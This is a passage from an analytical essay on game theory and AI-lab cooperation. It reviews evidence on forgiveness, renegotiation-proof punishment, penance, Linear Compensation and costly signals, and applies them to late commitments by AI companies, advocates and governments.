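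The best-known evidence for forgiveness comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Contestants submitted programs that each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other program. Tit for tat won both tournaments, the first against 13 other entries and the second in a field of 63. Axelrod attributed its success partly to its readiness to retaliate and to return to cooperation, but the matches had no errors.

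Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the replays. When they gave every move a 1% chance of error, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat lost first place to a program that cooperated 61% of the time. That is only slightly below the average, so the result isn't a win for harshness. The original contestants also had no reason to write programs that could recover from errors.

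One program came close to winning the original contest and did better than tit for tat once there were errors. Otto Borufsen built it from tit for tat, adding ways out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves, the program also checked how often its opponent had cooperated, and it switched to defection if the opponent looked random or mostly hostile. So it forgave single incidents quickly but acted on the opponent's longer record. In a larger field without errors that included more recent strategies, Knight and colleagues found that Borufsen's program came second, between two generous variants of tit for tat.

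### What people do when errors are possible

Tournaments test programs against each other, and people may play differently. In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, volunteers knew the error rate and learned when an error had changed their own move, but never when one had changed their partner's. The experimenters ran all four payoff sets with an error rate of 1/8, and ran the most favourable set also at 1/16 and with no errors.

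The table gives cooperation rates in the last four games of each session. The rows below them show the points each strategy could expect in a game, given the mix of strategies the experimenters estimated people were using. Point totals are comparable only within a column, because the stakes differ between columns.

| Error rate 1/8 | Benefit 1.5 × cost | 2 × cost | 2.5 × cost | 4 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
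| Cooperation in first rounds | 54% | 75% | 79% | 76% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Lenient grim trigger (two bad rounds) | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Tit for tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Two tits for two tats | 1.86 | 8.89 | 14.72 | 29.62 |

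Leniency was advantageous when the benefit of cooperation was at least twice its cost, and forgiveness was advantageous only at higher ratios. At a ratio of 2, the best strategy in use was lenient grim trigger, which never forgives. At 2.5 it was two tits for two tats. At 4 it was tit for two tats, which forgives most readily, and ordinary grim trigger earned about a fifth less.

People were more lenient when they knew that errors could happen. In the most favourable treatment without errors, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42% of the time, compared with 77% at an error rate of 1/16 and 66% at 1/8. They returned to cooperation after a breakdown in 19%, 47% and 32% of possible cases, respectively. The 1/16 error rate did not visibly reduce overall cooperation, which was 82% there and 78% without errors, but at 1/8 it fell to 59%. Nobody appears to have used win-stay,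 lose-shift, and it would have earned only 25.4 points in the most favourable treatment.

Some strategies defect in the first round and then behave like tit for two tats or lenient grim trigger, roughly as a company does when it takes an early advantage and joins the commitment later. In all three treatments where cooperation was profitable, such a strategy would have earned more than any strategy people used. The advantage was 0.2% at the highest benefit-to-cost ratio and about 5% at a ratio of 2. Almost nobody tried it, perhaps because they didn't think of it or because so small a gain was hard to notice, but companies with analysts and years to prepare might notice it.

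It is hard to tell exactly which rules people followed. When Bigoni and colleagues reanalysed the data with penance added to the list of possible strategies, the estimated share of people playing tit for tat fell to zero in four of the six treatments, and penance accounted for 7% to 17% of players. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, offers a simpler account, based on about 37,000 decisions in games without imposed errors. People cooperated about 90% of the time after mutual cooperation, 30% after one player had defected alone and 10% after mutual defection. The 30% rate applied to both the defector and the player they had defected against, which looks more like wavering than like penance or tit for tat. But Fudenberg and colleagues tested whether such chance forgiveness could explain the leniency they saw in the noisy games, and concluded that most of it came from people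 looking back more than one round.

### When players can see intentions

People look back over several rounds partly to work out whether a defection was deliberate. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, kept the 1/8 error rate but showed each player both the partner's intended move and the actual move.

| Cooperation in all rounds | Benefit 1.5 × cost | Benefit 4 × cost |
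|---|---|---|
| Errors, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Errors, intentions visible | 60% | 75% |
| No errors | 49% | 78% |

Cooperation recovered to about its level in the games without errors. When a partner's intention and actual move differed, players followed the intention 82% of the time. They also went back to simple rules based only on the previous round, so much of the leniency in the earlier experiment probably made up for not knowing a partner's intent.

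A minority of players still cared about outcomes. When cooperation was worth little, about 15% punished accidental defections as well as deliberate ones, and when it was worth a lot, about 19% did not punish a partner that had meant to defect but cooperated by accident.

Information about intent has less effect when it is general. Earlier experimenters found that people forgive more readily once they know that others sometimes make mistakes, and *Playing repeated games with large language models* reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, likewise resumed cooperating after being told this. But a general warning applies equally to honest and dishonest partners, while players who could see each other's intentions could tell them apart. An outside investigator who can read internal documents about a missed commitment is closer to the position of those players.

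### When harsh rules win

The clearest human evidence for harshness comes from the lowest-benefit treatment with hidden intentions, where always defecting earned the most and grim trigger came second. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) presents an evolutionary model in which the success of harshness also depends on the stakes. Players took turns to move and made occasional errors, and strategies that scored well became more common. The paper's Forgiver strategy defects once after a defection, then offers cooperation again whatever the other side did in the meantime.

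| Benefit of cooperation | Runs ending in a population led by Forgiver | Runs ending in grim trigger | Runs ending in constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × cost | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| 3 × cost | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 5 × cost | 93% | 3% | 1% |

A player using Forgiver corrects an accident within three rounds but loses to a constant defector every second round. That loss is worthwhile when renewed cooperation brings a large gain and enough partners are willing to cooperate. Zagorsky and colleagues also found that higher error rates could sharply reduce the chance of reaching the cooperative outcome, so noise favors forgiveness only up to a point.

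In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), selection leads players to strategies that achieve the best joint payoff in a wide range of games, but in some games they lose part of that payoff once the minimum rate of random moves reaches about 1%. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports that cooperation fell from 84% without errors to 74% at an error rate of 10% and 55% at 20%. Results at the 20% error rate varied so much between runs that the average doesn't reliably predict any single run.

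*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) offers less support for forgiveness at the start of a relationship. Its simulated agents adjust how often they cooperate after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects. When the agents start from an even spread of all possible strategies, each does better at first by becoming less forgiving. Fast learners soon stop forgiving altogether, while some slow learners continue to forgive. An actor that knows little about the others in its field may therefore be right to think that forgiving would not benefit it yet, even if everyone would do better once enough actors forgave.

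In all these models, errors are honest. In practice, an actor that broke a commitment on purpose has an incentive to call it an accident. In 2026 Dannenberg and Lumkowsky reported three laboratory experiments with 860 participants in total in *The Role of Signals, Forgiveness, and Reputation for Cooperation (FORGIVE)*. In the first, players could defect while signaling that they had cooperated. Many did, and both cooperation and forgiveness declined. So forgiveness depends on how likely an excuse is to be true as well as on the number of accidents.

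In the second experiment the errors were random, but players could see how their partners had behaved in earlier games. They became quicker to punish a first defection, possibly because they did not want to look exploitable. Advocates and governments also respond to one company while others watch, so they may punish accidents more readily than they would in private. In the third experiment, participants judged other people's conduct. They generally thought defection was bad whatever the circumstances, but they did not penalise players who had forgiven it. This is some evidence against the fear that onlookers will disapprove of forgiveness, but not against the fear that the next company will see a forgiving responder as an easy target.

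## Will the injured parties really refuse to make peace?

Grim trigger deters only if the offender expects the injured party to carry it out, and the injured party has a strong reason not to. Suppose Lab B has defected once against Lab A, which plays grim trigger. At a discount factor of 7/8, carrying out the punishment is worth 0 to each lab from then on, while returning to cooperation is worth 48 to each. Lab B only has to propose resuming cooperation, and both labs gain equally if Lab A agrees.

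The earlier case for grim trigger covers only what a player gains by departing from a plan on its own. But labs that can talk to each other can agree to drop the punishment, and Lab B can foresee this before it defects. If it expects a pardon, defecting brings 8 points now and 42 later, for a total of 50, compared with 48 for cooperating. So it defects, and it has the same reason to defect in every later round.

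Farrell and Maskin find the usual argument for grim trigger inconsistent. Players who believe that cooperation can last will not abandon it over one past act of cheating, even if they agreed in advance to do so.

### Punishments that both sides would cancel

An equilibrium of a repeated game includes a plan for what the players do after each possible history. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of these plans is better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails this test because its plan gives the labs 48 each before a defection and 0 each after one. After a defection, both labs therefore want to go back to the earlier plan.

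Constant defection passes this test because it has only one plan, so the players have no other plan to return to. Farrell and Maskin therefore add a stricter test. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is also strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its plans is worse for both players than what some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium offers.

In 1983 Farrell conjectured that constant defection was the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that would survive renegotiation. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986; published 1989) disproved the conjecture, which a review of the published version calls "spectacularly wrong". Van Damme showed that patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum it can guarantee itself, using punishments that the punisher always gains from carrying out.

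### Why penance survives

Penance is a punishment of this kind. Lab B makes amends for defecting by cooperating for one round while Lab A defects. The rule has to satisfy both labs at three points.

1. Lab A must want to carry out the punishment. It gets 8 in the round of penance instead of the 6 it would get by pardoning Lab B at once, and later rounds are the same either way. At a discount factor of 7/8, Lab A's total is 50 with the penance and 48 without it, and Lab B's is 40 with it and 48 without it. Lab B would like to skip the penance, and Lab A says no.
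2. Lab B must be willing to do the penance. If it accepts, it gets −2 now and 6 in the next round. If it refuses by defecting, it gets 0 now but still owes the penance, so it gets −2 in the next round. Accepting is at least as good when −2 + 6δ ≥ −2δ, or δ ≥ 0.25.
3. Lab B must prefer not to defect in the first place. Cooperating brings 6 now and 6 in the next round, while defecting brings 8 now and −2 in the next. Cooperating is at least as good when 6 + 6δ ≥ 8 − 2δ, which again gives δ ≥ 0.25.

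Grim trigger has the same threshold, so ruling out punishments that the labs would cancel does not make cooperation harder to sustain. Farrell and Maskin (1989) confirm in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, a short reply to van Damme, that this holds for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in general.

In some versions of the game, one round of penance is too mild. With the payoffs from Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko's experiment, one round would require a discount factor of at least 0.75, but two rounds would require only 0.5, the same as grim trigger.

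Longer penance also works against large temptations. At a discount factor of 7/8, one round of penance deters Lab B from taking a one-off prize of up to 13 points, while grim trigger deters it from taking one of up to 48. But Lab B would accept up to ten rounds of penance rather than be shut out forever, and the threat of ten rounds deters it from taking a prize of up to about 47 points. So when two labs see each other's moves correctly, the threat of permanent punishment deters almost nothing that a long but finite penance would not.

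All this assumes that the labs cannot pay each other. If they could, Lab B would offer Lab A slightly more than 2 points to skip one round of penance, and both would gain. But the fine that replaces the penance must be at least 2 ÷ δ, or about 2.3 points, to deter the next defection, so Lab A would have to demand more than the smallest sum that leaves it better off.

### Relationships that offer no penance

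Penance works in the prisoner's dilemma because one pair of moves both hurts the offender and rewards the injured party. Farrell and Maskin's general condition requires a punishment of this kind for every player. It must hold the offender below its normal payoff, even if the offender replies as well as it can, and give the other player at least its own normal payoff.

Other games meet this condition only partly or not at all. Farrell and Maskin calculate that when two firms collude on prices, an agreement to share the whole monopoly profit is renegotiation-proof only if each firm gets almost a third of it. If the agreement didn't have to be renegotiation-proof, patient firms could enforce any split that gave both of them something. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where both players lose if they choose the same thing, no cooperation survives renegotiation. Players who took turns winning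 would average half a point each, compared with a third of a point from random play. But any punishment that lowers one player's score also lowers the other's, so no renegotiation-proof punishment can keep them taking turns.

The trust game between an advocate and a company has the same problem. The advocate gets at most 6 points in a round, and only when the company honours its trust and also gets 6. Any punishment that takes the company below 6 therefore takes the advocate below 6, and both would gain by cancelling it, however patient they are. If the advocate can punish only by withholding trust, full cooperation in this game is never renegotiation-proof.

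Advocates may still refuse sometimes. An advocate who concludes that the company is now less than one quarter likely to keep its word will refuse to trust it because doing so is a bad bet, and a plea to forget the past does not improve the odds. But the advocate will refuse for this reason only as long as its estimate stays that low. An advocate who wants to punish a company it would otherwise trust needs the company to contribute something during the punishment, so that the advocate gets some benefit while it withholds trust.

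### More than two injured parties

Peace becomes more tempting when several parties have to do the punishing. Suppose there are three labs, and each lab's restraint still takes 2 points from it and gives each of the others 8. If all three hold back, each gets 14. Lab B defects, then offers penance by cooperating for one round while Labs A and C defect. Labs A and C get 8 each. They would get 14 each if they forgave Lab B at once, so this time the injured parties want to make peace.

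In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how general this problem is. In his model, every country that cooperates gives something up and benefits all countries, including itself. The other countries punish an offender by defecting until it has made amends. They will carry out this punishment only if there are few enough of them, and the maximum number depends on the payoffs.

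Barrett concludes that countries can sustain the least cooperation when they have the most to gain from it. In one of Barrett's examples, a country that cooperates loses 149 points and gives every country, including itself, 1 point. As many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but 150 countries would gain only 1 point each. In another example, a country that cooperates loses 4 points and gives every country, including itself, 3 points. Five countries would gain 11 points each if they all cooperated, but no more than two can sustain cooperation. If the five decide once and for all whether to sign a treaty, two sign and get 2 points each, while the three that stay out get 6 each.

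Barrett also finds that this holds even if countries always keep the treaties they sign. The worst a member can do is behave as it would outside the treaty, so a treaty that gives countries enough reason to join already gives them enough reason to comply. On this account, refusals to join are harder to deal with than lapses by members.

One solution is a treaty that demands less of its members. Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* relaxes the usual standard of rationality somewhat and finds that countries often do better with a treaty that everyone joins, with terms set to give the highest total payoff possible under full participation. Such a treaty can be broad but shallow, whereas a more demanding one attracts fewer members. The next table compares the options for the three labs.

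| Arrangement | Points per round for A, B and C | What holds it together |
|---|---|---|
| Deep and narrow: A and B hold back fully, C stays out | 6, 6, 16 | If A or B left, the other would stop too, and all would get 0 |
| Broad and shallow: all three hold back four-sevenths as much | 8, 8, 8 | An offender does a full round of restraint, which gives the other two 8 each, so they gain nothing by waiving it |
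| Broad and deep: all three hold back fully | 14, 14, 14 | Only one of the injured labs punishes |

The last row illustrates the reply to Barrett. Asheim and Holtsmark (2009) show in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* that if countries are patient enough, an efficient climate treaty that includes everyone can always be weakly renegotiation-proof. They conclude that there is no need to choose between breadth and depth. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011) explain in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* that a smaller number of players do the punishing in earlier models of this kind.

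Suppose only Lab A defects in return after Lab B defects, while Labs B and C cooperate. Lab A gets 16 in that round instead of 14, so it won't waive the punishment. Lab B gets 6, which is enough of a loss to deter it at the usual threshold of 0.25. But Lab C also gets 6, although it did nothing wrong.

Whether this punishment would really happen depends on who decides. Weak renegotiation-proofness requires only that the parties do not all gain by cancelling the punishment, and this one qualifies because Lab A would lose. Barrett asks what the injured parties would do collectively. Labs A and C get 22 points between them if they punish and 28 if they forgive, so Lab C could offer to make up Lab A's loss in return for peace. Farrell and Maskin doubted that weak renegotiation-proofness, their own concept, was the right one for more than two players, because a few of the players could make a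 deal without the rest.

Signing a short agreement that leaves room for a latecomer can put pressure on that country to join. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) surveys models of climate treaties in which at most three countries join, and shows how to get beyond three. If a country stays out, the others can sign a short agreement and reopen it soon, hoping that the missing country will join next time. Meanwhile they invest less in green technology, because a country that has already invested tends to get a tighter emissions limit in the next negotiation. The lower investment also hurts the country that stayed out, which gives it a reason to join from the start.

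### Linear Compensation

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou devised a rule for many players that avoids making innocent parties pay for the punishment. They call it Linear Compensation. Each player has a target, which is its agreed contribution to some common good. After each round, the rule sets what each player owes in the next one:

new liability = target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall)

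*Keeping climate in check*, an earlier draft by Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, illustrates the rule with three gardeners who grow carrots and share the harvest equally. Berta farms three square metres less than she should. Suppose each gardener's target is 10 square metres and the factor is 2. The average shortfall is then 1 square metre. In the next round, Berta owes 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 square metres more than her target, while Alice and Celia each owe 2 less, since 2 × (0 − 1) = −2. Their liabilities are 14, 8 and 8, which still add up to 30.

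Because the total stays the same, the parties cannot all gain by renegotiating. If the targets add up to the best possible total, no other arrangement can produce a larger gain to share, so any change that helped Berta would hurt Alice or Celia. If only the offender had to owe more, with interest, as under the Kyoto Protocol, the total would rise above the best level, and everyone would gain by cancelling the excess.

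The next table shows what happens if Berta makes up her shortfall in round 2 and what happens if she keeps farming only 7 square metres.

| Round | Berta makes amends: Berta owes | Alice and Celia each owe | Berta stays at 7: Berta owes | Alice and Celia each owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 19.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 26.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 35.9 | −3.0 |

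The response is proportionate, so a small slip leads to a small correction, and it ends as soon as the offender complies. The factor has to be large enough to cancel what a player gains by falling short. If all players benefit equally from the common good, any factor above 1 ÷ δ is enough, which is about 1.14 when the discount factor δ is 7/8. Heitzig and colleagues prove that no group of players can then gain by falling short together, a possibility the two-lab calculations could not address.

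They also consider what happens when new members join or new estimates change the targets. The players can negotiate new targets, but the rule still counts earlier shortfalls against those who owe them, so a latecomer can join on new terms without erasing what existing members owe.

### Where the assumptions fail

Linear Compensation requires everyone's contributions to be public after each round, but penance between two labs needs less information. At a discount factor of 7/8, one round of penance still deters a defection if the other lab has at least a 2 in 7 chance of noticing it. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that where monitoring is weak, players could make the rounds longer or base liabilities on older records, but both measures delay the response.

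The rule also assumes that players are rational and always expect each other to be. The other gardeners can respond to one shortfall at a time only because they expect Berta to comply in the next round, however often she has failed before. Real gardeners would probably stop expecting that after her third or fourth failure. Only the last liability matters under the rule, but people use the whole record to judge who is likely to comply.

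A player who can leave the agreement may prefer that to doing penance. Lab B earns 40 points in total if it makes amends and comes back, so it would do better to leave if it could earn more than 5 points a round outside the agreement. Heitzig and colleagues mention tariffs on countries that stay out of a climate agreement as one way to make staying out less attractive.

The others can also cut back only so far. By round 5, the formula requires Alice and Celia to farm a negative amount. A country could do the equivalent by emitting more than it had planned to emit without any agreement, but a lab that already does no safety testing cannot do less. Heitzig and colleagues offer a version with minimum liabilities, but it does not always deter large shortfalls.

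For AI safety, the most doubtful assumption may be that contributions add up. One tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so Alice can safely cut less when Berta cuts more. If the main danger comes from whichever lab is most careless, extra testing by one lab does not make it safe for the other two to test less. Penance would then have to reward the injured labs without making them less careful, for example by letting them sell first or giving them the offender's test results.

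It is also unclear how much credibility matters to real people. Heitzig and colleagues noted in 2011 that experiments on the question were rare and inconclusive. In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's games without errors, players rarely returned to cooperation after a breakdown, although both sides would have gained. But the players could not talk to each other, and making peace usually takes some conversation.

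### Making a refusal stick

A hard-liner can answer that the injured parties face outside pressure. If that pressure means Lab A would lose more by granting a pardon than the 6 points a round it would gain from renewed cooperation, Lab A will refuse to make peace, and such a refusal can last even if both sides are rational. A campaign group, for example, may lose supporters if it endorses a company they despise. A statute may bar an offender from public contracts, so that officials cannot waive the penalty even if they want to.

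*Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) opens with a parable about a tribe that hunts together and expels anyone who shirks. A powerful man named Uurguu stays home one day. He points out that the others will all have more meat if they let him hunt tomorrow, and asks them to forgive him, but they expel him at once.

In their model, members who cooperate also vote to expel anyone who defects, anyone who failed to vote against a defector, anyone who failed to vote against *that* person, and so on. The group shares the benefit of sparing Uurguu, but a member who tries to spare him faces expulsion alone. Unlike the punishments discussed so far, this works even when everyone knows which round is the last, provided that expulsion is worse than staying in a group where everyone defects. Everyone defects in the last round anyway, so the group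 loses nothing by expelling someone before it. The threat of expulsion is therefore credible at that point, and it supports cooperation in all the earlier rounds.

The model still does not show that a group will refuse peace if its members can all meet. Each member fears the others' votes, but together they could agree to spare Uurguu and not to punish anyone for it. Ruling out such an agreement requires something the members cannot bargain away. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that "a little morality", a small satisfaction in punishing wrongdoers, can make members strictly prefer to expel a defector when they would otherwise be indifferent. Expulsion in their model lasts only one round, though they note that permanent expulsion would work in much the same way.

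A public norm can also make a pardon hard to trust. Farrell and Maskin describe a version by the economist Geir Asheim in which any player can insist on returning to the norm at any time. Suppose the norm answers a defection with one round in which both labs defect. If Lab A offers to skip that round and Lab B cooperates, Lab A can defect, collect 8 points and claim it was following the norm. Lab B foresees this and rejects the offer. A permanent punishment is easier to waive. Under grim trigger, Lab A would get 8 points and then nothing if it betrayed a pardon, but 48 if it honoured it, so Lab B could believe the offer.

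The case for permanent punishment is stronger when one responder faces many offenders. In the trust game, an advocate who refuses a reformed company forever loses up to 48 points, and would lose 8 each time another company exploited them later. Refusal is therefore worthwhile if it prevents at least six such exploitations, after discounting to present value. An advocate who deals with one or two companies is unlikely to reach that number, but a regulator overseeing a whole industry might. Even then, permanent refusal should also be compared with a long penance, which might deter the other companies nearly as well and lose fewer points.

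Whether the parties can negotiate also matters. States negotiate treaties face to face, so Barrett thinks it reasonable to assume that they will find any peace that benefits all of them. The assumption is weaker for firms that cannot legally make agreements with each other, because they may not be able to negotiate openly. If competition law stops rival AI labs from discussing model release dates, a lab that has been shut out may have no lawful way to propose a truce. A threat of permanent punishment could then be more credible between labs than between governments, but the punishment would also be harder to undo if the original offence turned out to be a mistake.

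A group that punishes members who forgive can enforce a bad rule as firmly as a good one. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give an example with six players and two rounds, in which each player would get 200 points if everyone acted sensibly. If the group expels anyone who breaks a harmful custom, there is also an equilibrium in which all six follow the custom in the first round and get 125 points each.

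## What makes a late commitment believable?

Penance treats a past defection as a wrong that the offender can make up for. A responder can also treat it as evidence of what the offender will do next. The two approaches often lead to the same response, but they can differ when an actor has caused harm without intending it, or intended harm without causing it. If a lab breaks an agreement because of a contractor's mistake, it owes its rivals something, although they have learned little about its intentions. A lab that planned a breach and dropped the plan when a journalist found out owes its rivals nothing, but they have good reason to doubt its next promise.

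What an actor owes for its past conduct matters for deterrence. Whether to believe its late commitment depends on the evidence, including that conduct. Settling the debt does not erase this evidence, but stronger evidence can outweigh it.

### What a responder can learn from a signature

Suppose 30% of latecomers are sincere, meaning they intend to keep the commitment even when it becomes inconvenient. The responder can't tell which ones. When offered the agreement, 90% of the sincere latecomers sign. Signing brings good publicity and requires little, so 60% of the insincere ones sign too.

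Out of 100 latecomers, 27 of the 30 sincere ones and 42 of the 70 insincere ones sign. Since 27 of the 69 signers are sincere, a signature raises the responder's estimate that a latecomer is sincere only from 30% to 39%.

Now suppose signing is burdensome, perhaps because signatories must delay their next product, and only 10% of the insincere still sign. Then 27 sincere latecomers and 7 insincere ones sign, so a signatory has a 79% chance (27 in 34) of being sincere. This assumes the burden deters none of the sincere. If only half of all the sincere latecomers signed, the figure would be 68%, and the other 15 would be left out.

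This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. The size of the revision depends on how much more often sincere actors sign than insincere ones. In these examples, they sign one and a half times as often when the commitment demands little and nine times as often when it demands a lot. The actor's record affects the starting probability that it is sincere.

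| Chance of sincerity before signing | After a cheap signature | After a costly signature |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 93% |
| 30% | 39% | 79% |
| 10% | 14% | 50% |

A responder might use the bottom row for an actor that has already broken a similar promise. This record raises the amount of evidence the actor must supply, but some amount would always be enough unless the responder starts with a probability of zero. A responder who plays grim trigger acts as if its starting probability were zero.

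Some evidence suggests that latecomers deserve a lower initial estimate of credibility than early joiners. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied firms in Climate Challenge, a voluntary American programme from the 1990s. They found that late joiners were more likely than early joiners to cooperate only symbolically. In the working-paper version, they attribute the difference to the institutional pressures on each group and add that symbolic late joiners may endanger the whole agreement. This tendency among firms in one programme is enough to lower the initial estimate, but not to settle any particular case.

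### How sure does the responder need to be?

Let G be what the responder gains if the latecomer keeps its promise, L what it loses if the latecomer breaks it, and *p* the chance that the latecomer keeps it. Accepting the commitment is worth *p*G − (1 − *p*)L, and refusing it is worth nothing. Accepting is therefore at least as good when

*p* ≥ L ÷ (L + G).

With G = 6 and L = 2, as in the trust game between an advocate and a company, the threshold is 25%, so the advocate can accept the average latecomer without any signature. With L = 200, the threshold is 97%, and even the costly signature is far from enough.

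A loss of 200 might arise if a government dropped a bill because a lab had promised to do what the bill required, and the lab then released a dangerous model. A government could think the lab was probably sincere, bear it no grudge, and still refuse to drop the bill. This refusal looks like permanent punishment, but an observer can test whether it is. Someone who refuses because of the stakes would also refuse a newcomer with a clean record and the same chance of failure, and would change their mind if the possible loss shrank, while someone who wants to punish would do neither.

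Rearranging the formula gives the largest loss that a responder should risk. With G = 6, this is 2.6 points for a latecomer that is 30% likely to keep its word, 3.9 points at 39%, and 23 points at 79%. So if a responder treats sincerity and reliability as the same thing, the easy signature changes its decision only when the possible loss is between 2.6 and 3.9 points. It would have accepted the latecomer anyway if the possible loss were smaller, and should still refuse if it were larger.

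A sincere company can still be unreliable, for example if it loses key staff or runs out of money. If sincere actors keep 95% of their promises, a responder that needs 97% reliability should refuse even an actor it knows is sincere. More evidence of good intentions won't help. To accept the commitment, the responder has to find a way to lose less if the promise fails.

Repeated interaction lowers the threshold. At a discount factor of 7/8, a sincere partner is worth 48 points instead of 6, while an insincere one can do damage only once before the responder shuts it out. The threshold then falls from 25% to 4% when the loss L is 2, and from 97% to 81% when L is 200. When the stakes are small, trusting a latecomer once risks little. But the calculation assumes that an insincere latecomer betrays that trust in the first round, and a patient one might behave well until the stakes are high.

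Several costly acts together also give less evidence of sincerity than they might seem to. Two such acts, each nine times as common among sincere actors as among insincere ones, would raise the responder's confidence that an actor is sincere from 30% to just over 97%. This calculation assumes that insincere actors who perform the first act are no more likely than other insincere actors to perform the second. In practice, those who perform the first are probably rich or determined, and most of them would perform the second too.

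### Signals that an insincere actor would not pay for

A costly signal is an act that shows intent because an insincere actor would find it too expensive. Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, work out how expensive it has to be when somebody apologises for having exploited a partner. An insincere apologiser wants forgiveness in order to exploit the partner once more, so it will never pay more than one exploitation is worth. A sincere one wants the relationship back, and will pay up to the value of all the cooperation still to come. Any price in between separates them:

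value of one exploitation < price < value of future cooperation.

For the two labs, exploiting the other once is worth 8 points. When the chance of another round is 7/8, a lab can expect seven more rounds of cooperation at 6 points each, or 42 points. A sacrifice of between 8 and 42 points would make a late commitment believable, because only a sincere lab would gain by making it. If the chance of another round falls below 4/7, future cooperation is worth less than 8 points and no such sacrifice exists. A sincere lab near the end of a race may therefore have no way to prove its sincerity.

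A large company usually has more to gain from breaking a commitment than a small one, so the same payment is weaker evidence when it comes from the large company. Ohtsubo and Watanabe define sincerity by how much the apologiser values the particular relationship, not as a fixed trait. A company that makes a real sacrifice to win back a regulator has shown that it wants a good relationship with that regulator, but much less about how it will treat campaigners, or the same regulator after a change of government.

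Three experiments with Japanese students tested whether people respond to the cost of an apology. In the first, 60 students imagined that a friend had kept their electronic dictionary for a week when they needed it. They rated the friend's apology as more sincere if the friend also bought them lunch. Since a free lunch may put people in a good mood, the second experiment used costs that gave the victim nothing, such as cancelling a flight to come and apologise sooner. Its 77 students also found the costly apologies more sincere.

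In the third experiment, 42 students were each told that an anonymous partner had kept 800 yen out of 1,000 and given them 200. (The partner didn't exist.) All the students then received the same handwritten apology. Half believed that the partner had sent it for free, and half believed that the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen for the right to write it. When the students could send a complaint, 7 of the 21 who had received the free apology did so, compared with 1 of the 21 who had received the paid one. That student added a note doubting that the partner would really pay.

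In a follow-up experiment, students imagined a friend who waited an hour outside their workplace to apologise, or a friend who apologised without going to any trouble and happened to be stranded at a station for an hour by a train accident. The hour was equally unpleasant, but on a five-point scale the friend who chose to wait scored 4.67 for sincerity and the stranded one scored 3.41, which was lower than the score for an ordinary apology with no hardship. If people judge companies in the same way, even a large fine from a court or regulator will do little to make a company's new commitment believable, and accepting a burden that nobody could have imposed should do more.

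The experiments are small, and forgetful friends are very different from AI companies. Kobe University noted in 2019 that research on how people perceive apologies had dealt mainly with individuals, although companies and governments apologise too.

### When cheap words work

Other experiments suggest that words alone can help. Ho (2012), in *Apologies as Signals*, had people play a version of the trust game and found that the words "I am sorry" changed behaviour much as the theory predicted. Ohtsubo and Watanabe, discussing an earlier draft of Ho's paper, report that free apologies helped and that raising the cost made no significant difference. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Explaining Cheap Signals and Trust Re-Extension*, describe how strangers known to have breached trust often win it back with promises and apologies that cost nothing.

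Believing an apology is different from acting on it, and separating the two resolves part of the disagreement. Ohtsubo and Watanabe say that forgiveness depends on the chance that the offender is sincere, the possible gain from the relationship and the possible loss from further exploitation, which are the three quantities in the threshold. If the possible loss is small, people can sensibly forgive someone they only half believe. Ohtsubo and Higuchi's main point is the title of their paper, *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*. So the success of words alone in a laboratory, where nobody can lose much, is weak evidence that a government should accept them when L is 200.

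In Ho's theory, an apology that requires no sacrifice can also be honest if something else deters lying, such as later punishment for apologies that turn out to be false. Ohtsubo and Watanabe doubt that such threats work when they come from the person accepting the apology. Someone who says "I will punish you if you do it again" has just declined to punish, so the offender may conclude that the threat is empty. They credit this point to the economist Thomas Schelling. The objection is weaker when the penalty does not depend on the forgiver's willingness to punish, as with a contract that a court will enforce.

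*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that tested different apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The most effective included a coupon for a future trip. In some cases apologising did worse than not apologising, particularly when the company had apologised before. The experiment measured customers' reactions to the company, not its later conduct, so the result shows what persuades people, which may differ from what should. Still, the reaction to repeated apologies is reasonable, because each repetition is evidence that the previous apology changed nothing.

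### How much should it cost to stay in an agreement?

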